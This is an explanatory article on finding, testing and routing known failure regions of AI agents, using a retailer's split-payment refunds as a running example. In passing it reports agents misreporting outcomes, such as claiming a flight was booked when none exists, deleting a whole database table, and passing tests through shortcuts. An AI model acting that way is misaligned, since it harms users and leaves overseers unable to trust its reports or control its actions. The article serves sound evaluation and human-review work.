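# Documenting known failure regions of AI agents and routing them to explicit handling or human review

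## What a failure region is and what can be done about one

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools that act on the world. A shop's agent might look up an order, read the result, issue a refund and email the customer. Agents that do well on average can still do badly on identifiable kinds of cases. A failure region is a set of inputs or situations, defined by a condition, where the agent errs clearly more often than elsewhere or is markedly uncertain. Developers who know of a failure region can enter it in a maintained list, the failure register, and decide how to handle its cases. Software can apply a treatment the developers fixed in advance to the cases in some regions, but a person has to review the cases in others.

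The word "agent" has no standard definition, as *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) acknowledges. The paper defines an agent, much as above, as a language model that decides at each step whether to call a tool or reply to the user, and that reads each tool's output before its next decision. Ordinary software, often called a harness, runs the tool calls and returns the results to the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together. A failure region is therefore a property of both together, and changing either one can move it.

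A trace is the full record of one agent run, including its inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results. Anthropic distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, an agent may end a run by saying it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

A failure mode is a kind of error the agent makes, not the situation in which it makes it. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) reports four recurring modes in 900 traces from three models: acting on a guess without checking, replacing a missing item with a plausible substitute, getting distracted by irrelevant data, and breaking down under heavy workloads. These descriptions help with repair but are less useful for routing, because software can rarely detect that an agent is about to guess, though it can easily detect that an order has two payments.

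The same bad result can also come from different failure modes. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, give the example of a missing report: the computation may have been too hard, or the agent may have finished it but stopped before saving the file. The two need different fixes, so for each failure they record separately what the agent did wrong, under what condition, and what would have corrected it. From 1,244 failures they derived 536 descriptions of failure modes, detail that the label "task failed" leaves out.

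### What an average score leaves out

A hypothetical retailer's customer-service agent handles 10,000 requests a week and gets 95% of them right. Of the 10,000 requests, 200 are refunds on orders paid with two payment methods, such as a gift card and a credit card. The agent gets 70% of those right. One of its failure modes on these refunds is to send the whole sum to the credit card.

| | Requests a week | Errors | Share right |
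|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds on orders with two payment methods | 200 | 60 | 70% |
| All other requests | 9,800 | 440 | 95.5% |
| All requests | 10,000 | 500 | 95% |

So refunds make up 2% of the traffic but produce 12% of the errors, and their error rate is nearly seven times that of everything else. They barely affect the average, because it weights each kind of request by its share of the traffic. The overall figure would rise to 95.6% if the agent handled all 200 refunds correctly and fall to 93.6% if it got them all wrong. A manager who watches the weekly score could miss either change.

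Real agents show the same pattern. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agents on 120 scenarios with identical, prepared tool responses, many of them faulty. The best agent got 105 right. It got only 29 right on the 40 scenarios in which a tool returned stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data, compared with 76 of the other 80 (95%). This was the weakest category for all five agents. In one scenario, which asked for India's current population, three of the five presented a 2011 census figure as current. The testers chose how often such faults occurred, so the scores don't measure how much damage these faults do in live use. They do show that a strong agent can have a weakness that its total score doesn't reveal.

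In *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) measured how much an overall pass rate hides a fault in one component. They tested a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders, using 238 tests grouped by component, and broke one component at a time. When they disabled the rule that decides when to escalate to a higher tier, the pass rate on that rule's tests fell by 50 percentage points, while the overall pass rate fell by 4.6. Across six local faults of this kind, the affected group's pass rate fell by 25 to 91 points and the overall rate by 1.7 to 5.9. The researchers acknowledge that the large drops are partly built in, since each group of tests is designed to exercise the component they broke. The small drops depend on the size of the suite, because an average over a larger and more varied set of cases reveals less about any one part. With only 16 tests, written for a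 second client, the same kinds of fault moved the overall rate by 6 to 38 points.

### Known errors, known uncertainty and cases nobody has examined

The retailer knows that its agent makes mistakes on the two-payment refunds because someone has compared what the agent did with what it should have done. The retailer cannot tell from these outcomes whether the agent showed any hesitation. An agent that has misunderstood how these refunds work may get them wrong with complete confidence.

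Finding uncertainty in a region is different from counting errors there. Suppose a customer who bought two jackets asks for a refund on "the jacket". The message doesn't make clear which one the customer means, and an agent that picks one will sometimes be right by luck. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) explains that in some regions the available information does not determine the answer, and more training data of the same kind will not help. A developer can often recognise such a region without counting any errors, for instance because the agent chooses differently each time it runs on the same message.

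A failure region may also lie among cases nobody has examined. The retailer's other 440 errors may be spread evenly across 9,800 requests, or half of them may come from a small group that no one has thought to separate out. The 95.5% figure would be the same either way. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of patients' images. Where nobody had labelled those subsets, even a test on fresh data could be falsely reassuring.

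To avoid false reassurance, Zhang and colleagues' system reports a component with no tests as uncovered, never as 100%. Four of their 23 groups had that status, including the agent's choice of tools and its memory. The same rule makes sense for a failure register. A kind of request that nobody has examined is not yet a failure region, but its absence from the register doesn't show that the agent handles it well.

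### Possible treatments

Once developers have found a region, they can do several things about it. For the retailer's split refunds the options look like this:

- Improve the model, or its instructions and tools, until the agent gets these refunds right unaided.
- Write a coded rule that calculates how much goes back to each payment method.
- Add an automatic check that compares the proposed refund with the payment record and blocks a mismatch.
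- Send these requests to a stronger, more expensive model.
- Have the agent refuse them and direct the customer to another channel.
- Have the agent put a clarifying question to the customer and keep the case itself.
- Escalate: pass the case, or the pending refund, to an employee for decision.
- Accept the errors and correct them when customers complain.

The coded rule, the automatic check, the stronger model and the refusal are all explicit handling, which means that the developer chooses the treatment in advance and software carries it out. In human review, an employee examines an escalated case.

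Which option works depends on the cause. A clarifying question would resolve the case of the two jackets, but it does little for the split refund, where the missing fact is in the payment record and the customer may not remember it. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) matches responses to causes. If a required detail is missing, the agent should ask for that detail by name. If it cannot confirm the state of a system, it should run one limited check and hand the case over if the check fails. If nobody has approved a binding step, it should state the consequences and wait for approval. This scheme addresses cases where the agent lacks information, confirmation or approval. It helps less when the agent has everything it needs and still gets the sum wrong, and a coded rule is a more natural remedy for that kind of error.

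If the retailer sends all 200 refunds to employees, the agent's coverage, the share of cases it completes without escalation, falls to 98%. Employees then handle 140 cases that the agent would have got right, along with the 60 it would have got wrong. Even if they make no mistakes, 440 errors a week remain in other cases. Whether escalating the refunds is worthwhile depends on how much an error costs the retailer compared with a review.

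### The operating domain and the reject option

Engineers of automated vehicles have long used a related idea, the operating domain (in full, operational design domain), which is the stated set of conditions under which a vehicle is meant to work, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. Hawkins, in *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, gives the example of cameras that work poorly when bright sunlight strikes them at an angle. Developers should write such limits down and then show that the vehicle drives safely within them, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a minimum-risk condition.

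International rules now include this idea. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft required manufacturers to describe the operating domain, including its geographic limits, road types, weather, lighting and traffic. Each country still decides whether to write the rules into its own law.

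*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes applying the concept to AI systems in general and remarks that nobody had extended it beyond vehicle-specific attributes. The concept does not transfer easily, because an operating domain sets an outer boundary, and the retailer's split refunds are well inside the work its agent is there to do. The developer therefore also has to map failure regions within the boundary. Customers' requests are harder to list than road surfaces, and Hawkins notes that even for roads, no published list of conditions is presented as complete.

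The other source is statistical. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a category, and a classifier with a reject option can decline to answer. The idea comes from machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to rejections, errors and correct readings. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out the general relation between error and rejection rates, along with the optimal rule for rejecting, which is to answer when the probability of the most likely category reaches a threshold and to reject otherwise. Raising the threshold reduces errors but rejects more cases, so the best threshold depends on how harmful errors are compared with rejections. *Learning with Rejection*, a later paper on the same problem, mentions a case very like the retailer's, in which an automated telephone system routes a call to a customer representative.

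Chow's rule needs trustworthy probabilities. If an agent is confident but wrong about split refunds, a threshold on its confidence will let those refunds through, and only a written condition ("the order has two payment methods") will stop them. But a written condition stops only the kinds of case that somebody has already found, so developers have reason to use both.

### Why agents are harder than classifiers

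An agent learns what it is dealing with as it works, whereas a classifier receives its whole input at the start and can decline before anything has happened. A customer may write only "please refund my order", and nothing marks the case as difficult until the agent opens the payment record. In the *AgentCheck* scenarios, the difficulty lay in what a tool returned partway through the task. A test applied only to the opening request will miss such regions.

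Errors also carry forward. An agent that takes five steps per request and gets each one right 99% of the time will complete only about 95% of requests correctly, if the steps are independent and it never recovers from a mistake. Real agents sometimes recover, but they also build on their mistakes. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe how an unverified assumption at the second step becomes the basis for everything after it.

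Some of an agent's steps cannot be undone. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a failure catalogued by Microsoft's AI Red Team in which an agent, told to "get rid of" a record, deleted the entire database table. The timing of an escalation therefore matters for an agent in a way it does not for a classifier. If the retailer's agent escalates after it has sent the full refund to the credit card, the employee has to repair the mistake. For this reason, the two researchers argue that abstention methods developed for single predictions do not transfer directly to agents. An agent deciding whether to stop has to account for the doubt built up over earlier steps and the actions it has already taken.

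An agent's behaviour also varies from run to run, so a weekly success rate like 70% can result from different patterns of failure. The agent might fail on the same 60 refunds every time, in which case some narrower condition probably explains them. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing on any of the 200, in which case it would get a given refund right three times in a row only about 34% of the time.

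An agent that carries on despite a gap in its knowledge usually leaves no record of that decision, and common tests do little to discourage this behavior. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point to the database tasks in AgentBench, a set of agent tests. The scoring of those tasks compares only the final state of a table with the correct one, so an agent that guesses a record number correctly scores as well as one that checked. They also cite an observation by Kapoor and colleagues that graders in tests of web agents give the same score, zero, to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

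## Finding failure regions by reading what the agent did

Someone has to notice that refunds on orders with two payment methods go wrong before the retailer can do anything about them. The basic way to notice is to read traces, which is called error analysis. In *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025) describe the version they teach to engineers and product managers. The reader chooses some traces, writes a free-form note on each failure, groups the notes into categories, counts them, and continues until new traces add nothing new. Husain and Shankar adapted the method from qualitative research, where the note-taking is called open coding and the grouping is called axial coding.

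### From notes to categories

Real traffic is better when there is any, but a developer whose agent has no users yet can write test requests. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, suggest listing the ways requests differ, such as the type of issue and the customer's mood, and writing 20 combinations by hand. A model can then produce more combinations and turn them into messages. The retailer could add the method of payment to the list, but a developer who thinks of that already has some suspicion of the problem.

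Someone who knows the business reads each trace, marks it pass or fail, and notes the first thing that went wrong. The note should describe what happened and leave the cause for later. Kortix's *Error analysis*, a set of instructions for doing this with an AI assistant, recommends writing "SQL missed the budget constraint" rather than guessing what the model failed to understand. A note on a failed refund might read, "Whole refund went to the credit card, but a gift card paid for part of the order." According to hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, readers should also record problems that are not the model's fault, such as a shipment notice that lacks a tracking link because the agent has no tool to fetch one.

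Noting only the first error saves work, because later errors often follow from it. If the retailer's agent never opens the payment record, it will calculate the wrong split, issue the wrong refund and email the customer a wrong confirmation, but the reviewer needs to write only one note. The rule is less helpful when the agent recovers from its first mistake. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) therefore ignores mistakes that the agent corrects without affecting the outcome. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the "decisive" error, the one whose later effects best explain the bad result.

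The reader starts without a checklist, because someone ticking off items can overlook a problem that isn't on the list, and because people's idea of a good result changes as they read. In the example on hamel.dev, a support agent escalates refunds exactly as the policy requires, and the reviewer sees how frustrating the process is for customers only after reading several conversations. Roig read all 900 traces without a checklist. When a pattern turned up in one model's traces, Roig checked whether it also occurred in the traces of the models read earlier.

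Grouping can begin after 30 to 50 traces. Kortix recommends 5 to 10 categories, each clear enough for someone else to apply. Similar notes sometimes belong in different categories. An agent might invent solar panels for a house or a customer's request for a tour, but the first error concerns the property and the second concerns the customer's wishes. A language model can propose groups, but it tends to go by wording, and may group a note about the app crashing with one about slow login because both mention logging in. The reader then goes back through the traces, marks each one yes or no for every category, and counts. The most frequent category usually takes priority, although a rare failure that loses money may matter more than a common one that only annoys people. When a failure has an obvious fix, such as adding a missing instruction to the prompt, developers can simply make it.

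### When to stop, and what 100 random traces miss

Husain's rule of thumb in *Why is “error analysis” so important in LLM evals*, an earlier version of the guide, is to read at least 100 traces and stop once about 20 have produced no new category. In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) keep the minimum of 100 traces but replace the 20-trace stopping rule with advice to continue for as long as you are still learning.

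The older rule can miss a failure region like the retailer's. The 60 failed refunds in that region are 0.6% of the week's 10,000 requests, so the chance that 100 random traces include none of them is 0.994¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. The chance of finding two or more is only about 12%, so a reader who finds any will usually find just one. A single odd refund among the five or so failures in the sample doesn't look like a category.

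The run of 20 traces is even weaker evidence. The agent gets 95% of requests right, so 20 random traces have a 36% chance of containing no failures at all. A reader could stop because the agent happened to do well, without learning anything about how it fails.

A reader needs about 3/*p* random traces to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of something that makes up a share *p* of the traffic. For the failed refunds, that is 500 traces. If a reader sees no sign of a certain failure in 100 random traces, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that it affects no more than about 3% of traffic.

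The rule is still reasonable for Husain's stated aim of finding the most common failures, since 100 random traces have less than a 1% chance of missing a failure that affects 5% of requests. But it is a poor way to fill a failure register, because it misses the refund region more often than not, and that region produces 12% of the retailer's errors.

### Weighting the sample

The 3/*p* formula implies that the reader needs fewer traces if they come from a pool where failures are more common. If a signal makes the failed refunds ten times as common in the pool as in ordinary traffic, reading 50 traces from the pool gives about the same chance of finding one as reading 500 ordinary traces. If the reader takes just ten refunds on orders with two payment methods, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. But the reader doesn't yet know to look at those refunds, so the sample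 has to rely on signals that tend to accompany failures in general.

Complaints, support tickets and poor ratings are the obvious signals for choosing which traces to read. Retries, unusually long traces and odd sequences of tool calls can also show that the agent was struggling. Husain and Shankar's FAQ recommends oversampling small groups, such as rare request types, because a proportional sample would include few of them. Actions such as refunds and cancellations deserve extra reading even if the agent errs no more often there, because each error does more harm.

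Husain and Shankar (2025) point out in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* that each of these signals has a blind spot. An extreme value may be unrelated to quality, and a model that flags likely failures favours the problems it can already detect. Complaints miss problems that customers don't report, which could matter a good deal here. A customer who paid partly with a gift card and gets the full refund on a credit card has exchanged store credit for money, and may see no reason to complain. Husain and Shankar therefore include some random traces in every batch.

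A weighted sample also distorts the overall error rate. Suppose the retailer reads 50 refunds from the region and 50 other requests. It should expect about 15 errors in the first group and two in the second, so the sample's error rate would be about 17% when the true rate is 5%. To recover the true rate, the retailer has to weight each group's error rate by its share of the traffic: 2% × 30% + 98% × 4.5% ≈ 5%.

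### From kinds of error to conditions on inputs

"Refund sent to the wrong payment method" is a failure mode, but a failure region needs a condition that a person or a program can check about a case. Error analysis for older kinds of machine learning started with such conditions. *Improve agentic performance with evals and error analysis part 1* describes much of it as identifying the types of input on which an algorithm fails. Generative models can go wrong in many more ways, so people reading an agent's work now tend to start with the errors and have to work back to the inputs.

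They can do this by listing what the traces in one category have in common: what the customer asked for, how they paid, how many items they bought, which tools the agent called and what those tools returned. The retailer's reader sees that every misdirected refund came from an order with two payment methods. The reader then pulls all the week's refunds on such orders, including the successful ones, and compares each with the payment record. Of the 200 refunds, 60 are wrong. The reader needs the successes because only a comparison of error rates shows which shared fact matters. Nearly all the failed traces may also be in English, for example, but so are nearly all the successful ones.

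Song and colleagues did something similar with stages of a task. They took 142 failed traces from five kinds of work, including retail and airline customer service, and broke each task into subtasks. For example, they split "modify the reservation" into judging whether the airline's rules allow the change and making the change, because the two can fail for different reasons. They marked the first subtask to fail in each trace, then divided each subtask's failures by the number of times it appeared. The weak point was judging whether a change was allowed in the airline tasks and filtering a list of products in the retail tasks. A label such as "incorrect information retrieval" would not have identified either of these subtasks.

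Some categories don't lead to a condition. If the agent's tone is wrong in every kind of request, there is no region to record, and the retailer should change the instructions instead. A condition can also apply to several of the request types a developer would have listed in advance. Husain and Shankar give the example of an agent that struggles with any question involving dates, from simple lookups to complicated aggregations. A condition drawn from a handful of traces still needs testing on fresh cases.

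### What software adds at scale

Husain and Shankar suggest spending half an hour reading 20 to 50 outputs. At that pace, one person would need 100 to 250 hours to read one week of the retailer's traffic. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that searches much larger collections by sorting the individual steps of each run. It can sort the steps in three ways.

The first is clustering. A model converts the text of each step into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that steps with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm groups the steps by their embeddings, and a language model reads a small sample from each group to name it. New steps go to the nearest group. Because the language model reads only the samples, the method takes little enough compute to run on every step.

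The second is text search. Tool names and error messages are worded much the same each time, so a database query can count them exactly if someone thinks to look for them.

The third uses categories written in ordinary language. A small decision model assigns each step to the category that fits, or to none, with a probability. In an experimental version, models also generate the categories. The decision model checks whether each category fits its steps, mixes several behaviours or overlaps with another, and a language model rewrites those that need changing. Dar used this to build 28 categories of small mistakes from 594 suspicious steps in about eight minutes. One category was drawing a conclusion from a failed search.

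Dar reports five problems that clustering revealed in real use. In one, a large group of steps all showed searches that had returned nothing, because a tool was silently reporting valid search patterns as non-matches. The agents had worked around this and often finished their tasks, so the problem wasn't visible in the outcomes. These are anecdotes, and they don't show how many problems the clusters missed.

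A larger demonstration used 10,515 runs in which four agents judged whether warnings from a code scanner pointed to real vulnerabilities. All four were wrong on 574 of the 2,737 warnings, compared with about 120 expected if their errors had been independent. A text search showed that 265 of the 574 came from a single code repository. The agents judged 58% of that repository's warnings to be real, compared with 5% in the answer key, and the code the agents cited did look exploitable. Dar concludes that the answer key may be wrong for that repository. Someone therefore has to read the cases to tell whether an apparent failure region reflects agent errors or bad labels.

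After setting that repository aside, Dar grouped the runs by the subject of the agent's verdict and found that accuracy ranged from 24% to 88%. The agents did worst on certain warnings about web-page code. They called 88% of these vulnerable, although no more than 18% of the warnings on any subject were real vulnerabilities. They did best on code they identified as third-party or not in production. Part of this gap may come from the grouping itself, because "not in production" is a reason for dismissing a warning, and 89% of all the warnings were false alarms, so dismissals were usually right. The groups also depend on what the agent writes at the end of its work, so to route such cases in advance, a developer would need to define them by something known earlier, such as the type of warning.

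The retailer would have a related problem, because customers may not mention how they paid, so clustering their messages would not separate the region. In Dar's demonstration, the text of a step contained the agent's reasoning and tool call, while the tool's output was stored separately. If the agent never mentioned the second payment method, that text would not show it. A query over the stored outputs would find it immediately, but only if someone already thought to check payment methods. Dar recommends using clusters and queries together, and acknowledges that long text is hard to cluster and that old categories can fit new behaviour badly.

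### How well models read traces

Many teams would like a language model to do the reading. Researchers usually use Cohen's kappa to measure how well such a model agrees with people, because it corrects for chance agreement. If *a* is the observed agreement and *c* the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). The correction can be large. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of two graders who each pass 90 of 100 items and agree on 90. Chance would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.44.

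*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 3,100 traces and used a model to assign the failures to seven categories. On 40 failed traces, the model's labels agreed with one human annotator's at a high kappa of 0.84, but two human experts labelling the same traces agreed with each other at only 0.61. The model may therefore have agreed less well with a different expert.

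Forty traces are also too few for a precise estimate. If a judge and a person agree on 35 of 40, their agreement over all traces could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 95%. With seven categories, there are fewer than six traces per category on average, too few to tell whether the judge is reliable on any particular one. And because all 40 runs had failed, the test could not measure how often the judge would find fault with a correct run. The retailer's agent gets 9,500 requests a week right, so a judge that wrongly flagged 5% of those would raise 475 false alarms, nearly as many as there are real errors.

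In a harder test, Bi and colleagues inserted known faults into 303 traces of successful runs, so they knew the right answer without relying on anyone's opinion. A judge that read the whole trace at once named the right type of fault, out of ten, in 18% to 21% of cases and the right step in 2% to 4%. Their own method turns the trace into a structured graph and then checks for each type of fault separately. It got the type right in 42% to 46% of cases and the step in 28% to 31%. The judges ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which are more than a year old, so current models may do better, although GPT-5.1 was not consistently better than GPT-4o. Inserted faults may also differ from natural ones.

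The two results are compatible, because it is easier for a model to agree with a person about the broad category of a failure than to find the exact step that caused it. Neither result justifies leaving the reading to a model. Husain and Shankar have a person annotate the first 30 traces unaided, since early suggestions can bias the reader. An AI agent then searches the remaining traces for similar failures, and the person accepts or rejects each one. The tool in *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) also updates the categories as the person works and picks the next traces to read.

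Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples of each failure mode for a judge that will run repeatedly. They reserve judges for failures that take human judgment to recognise. Two-payment refunds don't need a judge, because a few lines of code can compare each refund with the payment record and label all 200.

### What agents get wrong in large studies

Several groups have published lists of the errors they found.

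| Study | Traces | Kinds of error |
|---|---|---|
| Roig | 900, read by hand | Guessing, substituting, distraction, breakdown under load |
| Song and colleagues | 142 failures, labelled by the researchers | Missing information, losing track of position, mishandling tool results, breaking business rules, ignoring instructions, running out of turns or tokens |
| Wang and colleagues | Over 3,100, failures labelled by a model | Misreading the environment, misreading instructions, false assumptions, bad planning, forgetting constraints, compounding earlier errors, running out of memory |
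| Bi and colleagues | 303, with inserted faults | Ten types, covering reasoning, when to continue or stop, and the use of tools |

The lists overlap a good deal. In all of them, agents act without information they need or misuse information they have. Song and colleagues found the second problem more often. GPT-4.1 failed 11 of the 30 retail tasks they analysed. It mishandled tool results in five, ran out of turns or tokens in five, and broke a business rule in one. When the researchers gave a model only the data for a calculation it had got wrong, it consistently got the answer right. They blame the clutter of a long task, where the model must keep track of instructions, messages and tool results at once.

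Length also causes problems in another way. Wang and colleagues joined subtasks into increasingly long tasks and found that success stayed fairly steady at first, then fell sharply. Bad planning and forgotten constraints became more important as tasks grew. They attributed 72.5% of failures to what happens during a run, such as planning and misread instructions, and 27.5% to false assumptions and memory limits. Those shares come from the model judge, so the uncertainty from the 40-trace check applies to them too. The agents in both studies are also well behind current ones, so the proportions have probably changed.

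Lists like these can suggest what to look for once a reader has formed some categories of their own. Kortix warns against starting from them, because a fixed list encourages readers to see the failures on it. An entry such as "mishandles tool results" is also too general to lead a reader to a specific problem, such as failures on orders with two payment methods.

A list of failures also stops being accurate once repairs begin. Song and colleagues changed the retail tools to return sorted results and fetch a customer's orders automatically. Failures from mishandled results fell from five to one, and tasks no longer ran out of turns or tokens. But three tasks now failed because the agent ignored the user's instructions. This error had not appeared in the retail tasks before because the earlier failures had hidden it.

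## Testing whether a suspected failure region is real

A developer can be wrong about a suspected failure region in two ways. The failures may have clustered by chance, in which case new cases of the same kind will fail no more often than others. Or the cases may really fail more often, but not because of the condition the developer wrote down. Checking new cases can rule out chance, but finding out whether the condition causes the failures usually takes an experiment.

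### Ruling out chance

The retailer's reader noticed two-payment orders among one week's failed refunds, then counted 60 errors in that week's 200 refunds on such orders. Some of the evidence for the condition therefore comes from the cases that suggested it. To get independent evidence, the reader checks 30 refunds on two-payment orders from the following week. A script could check all 200 of that week's, but many kinds of failure require a person to judge each case, so a sample of 30 is more typical. The agent gets 21 of the 30 right, or 70%.

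So small a sample leaves a good deal of uncertainty. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, gives a 95% interval of about 52% to 83%. If *p* is the share right, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96, the two ends of the interval are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Roughly speaking, the interval contains every true success rate at which 21 out of 30 would be unsurprising. The agent's 95.5% success rate on other requests is far outside it. If the agent's true success rate on these refunds were 95.5%, only about one in 200,000 samples of 30 would contain nine or more errors.

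The textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives a similar interval here, 54% to 86%. It does worse when the agent makes few errors. For ten correct answers out of ten, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested both methods on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson method or a simple Bayesian alternative.

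All these formulas assume the cases are independent. If ten of the 30 refunds came from one promotion with faulty gift cards, the retailer might learn little more from those ten than from one refund. Bowyer and colleagues found that the textbook interval was unreliable for small sets of related questions, even with the usual correction for grouping. The retailer can avoid most of the problem by sampling across customers, dates and promotions.

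Finding few errors in 30 cases is weaker evidence than finding many. Suppose the retailer accepts a region as real if it finds at least four errors in 30 cases. An agent with the ordinary error rate of 4.5% would make at least that many 4% of the time, and an agent that errs on 30% of cases in the region would do so 99% of the time. But if the agent errs on 10% of cases there, more than twice its ordinary rate, the test will detect the region 35% of the time. With 120 cases and a threshold of ten errors, the chance of detecting it rises to 77%.

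### Testing many regions at once

Error analysis usually produces more than one suspected region. The retailer might have 40 candidates, defined by features such as country, number of items and time of day. Suppose it tests each at the 5% level, accepting a region if chance alone would produce a difference that large at most 5% of the time. If none of the 40 is real, it should still expect to accept about two. If the tests are also independent, the chance of accepting at least one is 87%.

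Picking the most striking candidates also exaggerates how bad they are. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) show this in *Measurement Under Selection*, where the model Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 115 questions about documents. They split the questions into two sets and searched the first for patterns. Of 34 properties of the questions, 20 were associated with a difference in error rate of at least ten percentage points. Only one of the 20 passed a test at the 5% level, fewer than the average of 1.7 that 34 such tests would produce by chance. For that property, the difference in error rate was 36 points in the first set and 5 in the second.

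One remedy is a stricter threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure aims to limit the average share of false findings among those accepted, for example to 10%. It ranks the candidates from lowest to highest p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. With 40 candidates, it compares the lowest p-value with 0.25%, the next with 0.5%, and so on up to 10%. It accepts the last candidate in the ranking that meets its threshold and every candidate ranked before it. The retailer's refunds would pass easily. The property with the 36-point difference had a p-value of 0.8%, which was too high for a list of 34.

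The procedure requires the number of candidates in advance, which is awkward for a developer who keeps thinking of new ones. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) uses alpha-investing instead. The developer starts with a budget for false findings, uses part of it on each test, and gets some back whenever a test finds a statistically significant result.

The other remedy is to test on fresh data. The retailer picks its candidate regions from one week's traffic, writes down their conditions, and tests them on the next week's traffic. Each of the two false regions has a 5% chance of passing again, so the expected number of false regions falls from two to 0.1. If the retailer uses the second week's errors to adjust the conditions, it needs a third week's traffic to test the new versions.

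Repantis and colleagues test suspected patterns using decoys and fresh data. They create the decoys by shuffling the labels that show which questions have a given property, so that any remaining link with the errors is accidental. With the real labels, the difference in error rate must exceed a threshold based on the decoys, then be at least ten points in the same direction on fresh questions. In their tests, the decoys had no advantage over Benjamini–Hochberg with the same fresh-data check. In simulations of the document questions with no real patterns, the decoy method reported at least one false pattern 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg.

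The method also missed many real patterns. With 55 to 80 questions in each set, it confirmed true differences of 5 to 15 points in fewer than 10% of simulations. A developer who applies strict tests to small samples will therefore discard many real regions with moderate differences along with the false ones.

### Whether the stated condition is the cause

Fresh data can't show that the condition itself causes the errors. Suppose orders with two payment methods nearly always contain several items, and the agent's real weakness is refunding one item out of several. Refunds on two-payment orders would go wrong again the following week, and the region would pass every test above. But a coded rule for splitting money between payment methods wouldn't fix the errors, and the agent would also fail on orders with several items and one payment method.

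In an experiment by Repantis and colleagues, a model answered 160 questions that each required it to find a code in a set of tables. It got 65% wrong when the path from a project to its code took three lookups, and 7.5% wrong when it took one. Their method confirmed six failure patterns, but five of them involved three-lookup questions. In one of these five, the tables were written out as running text, and the model got 57.5% wrong, compared with 29% of all other questions. There is no sign that this format made three-lookup questions harder, since the error rate for three-lookup questions in general was higher still, but the 57.5% result alone could suggest that it did.

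A developer can often make this kind of comparison with existing data. The retailer could compare two-payment orders for a single item with one-payment orders for several items. If it has too few orders of either kind, it has to create test cases.

### Testing an explanation on new tasks

Huang and colleagues built ProbeAgent to create such test cases automatically from benchmark tasks that an agent has failed. Each test has instructions, a working environment, a reference solution and a program that checks the result. ProbeAgent first checks that the reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails. A separate model then reviews the test for flaws. In 1,451 rounds of building, the first check rejected 349 tests and the reviewing model rejected another 638. The most common flaw was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work.

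When an agent fails a valid test, a model reads the trace and explains the failure. For one of the retailer's refunds, the explanation might be that the agent refunded the whole sum to the credit card because the order had two payment methods, and that it should have followed the payment record.

ProbeAgent then builds sibling tasks, which keep the suspected condition and change other things, such as the subject, the data or the tools. A sibling of the refund task might involve a hotel booking paid for with points and a card. The same agent attempts the siblings, and a model judges whether it makes the same error. If the error occurs in several attempts at one sibling, it counts once. The result determines how ProbeAgent classes the failure:

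| Class | Siblings tested | Siblings in which the error recurs | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent behaviour | At least 3 | At least two-thirds | 20 |
| Weak | At least 3 | Some, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 |
| Task-specific | At least 3 | None | 48 |
| Unverified | Fewer than 3 | Any number | 25 |

ProbeAgent had the budget to test 119 of the 239 explanations, and the table shows those 119. Of the 94 with enough siblings, about half recurred in none of them, and only about a fifth met the standard for agent behaviour. An explanation that sounds convincing after one trace is therefore often wrong, or much narrower than it seems.

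With only three siblings, chance can still affect the result. Suppose the retailer's agent has a 30% chance of failing on any two-payment refund. If it attempts each of three siblings once, it will get all three right 34% of the time, and the failure will look task-specific. ProbeAgent reduces this risk by running each test three times. With three attempts at each sibling, the failure has a 4% chance of looking task-specific and a 73% chance of counting as agent behaviour.

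A task-specific failure can still matter to a business. An agent that goes wrong only with the retailer's own payment tool may handle the hotel booking perfectly, but the retailer will still have 60 bad refunds a week. In its own tests, the retailer should vary only what varies in its traffic, such as the products, the number of items and the customer's wording.

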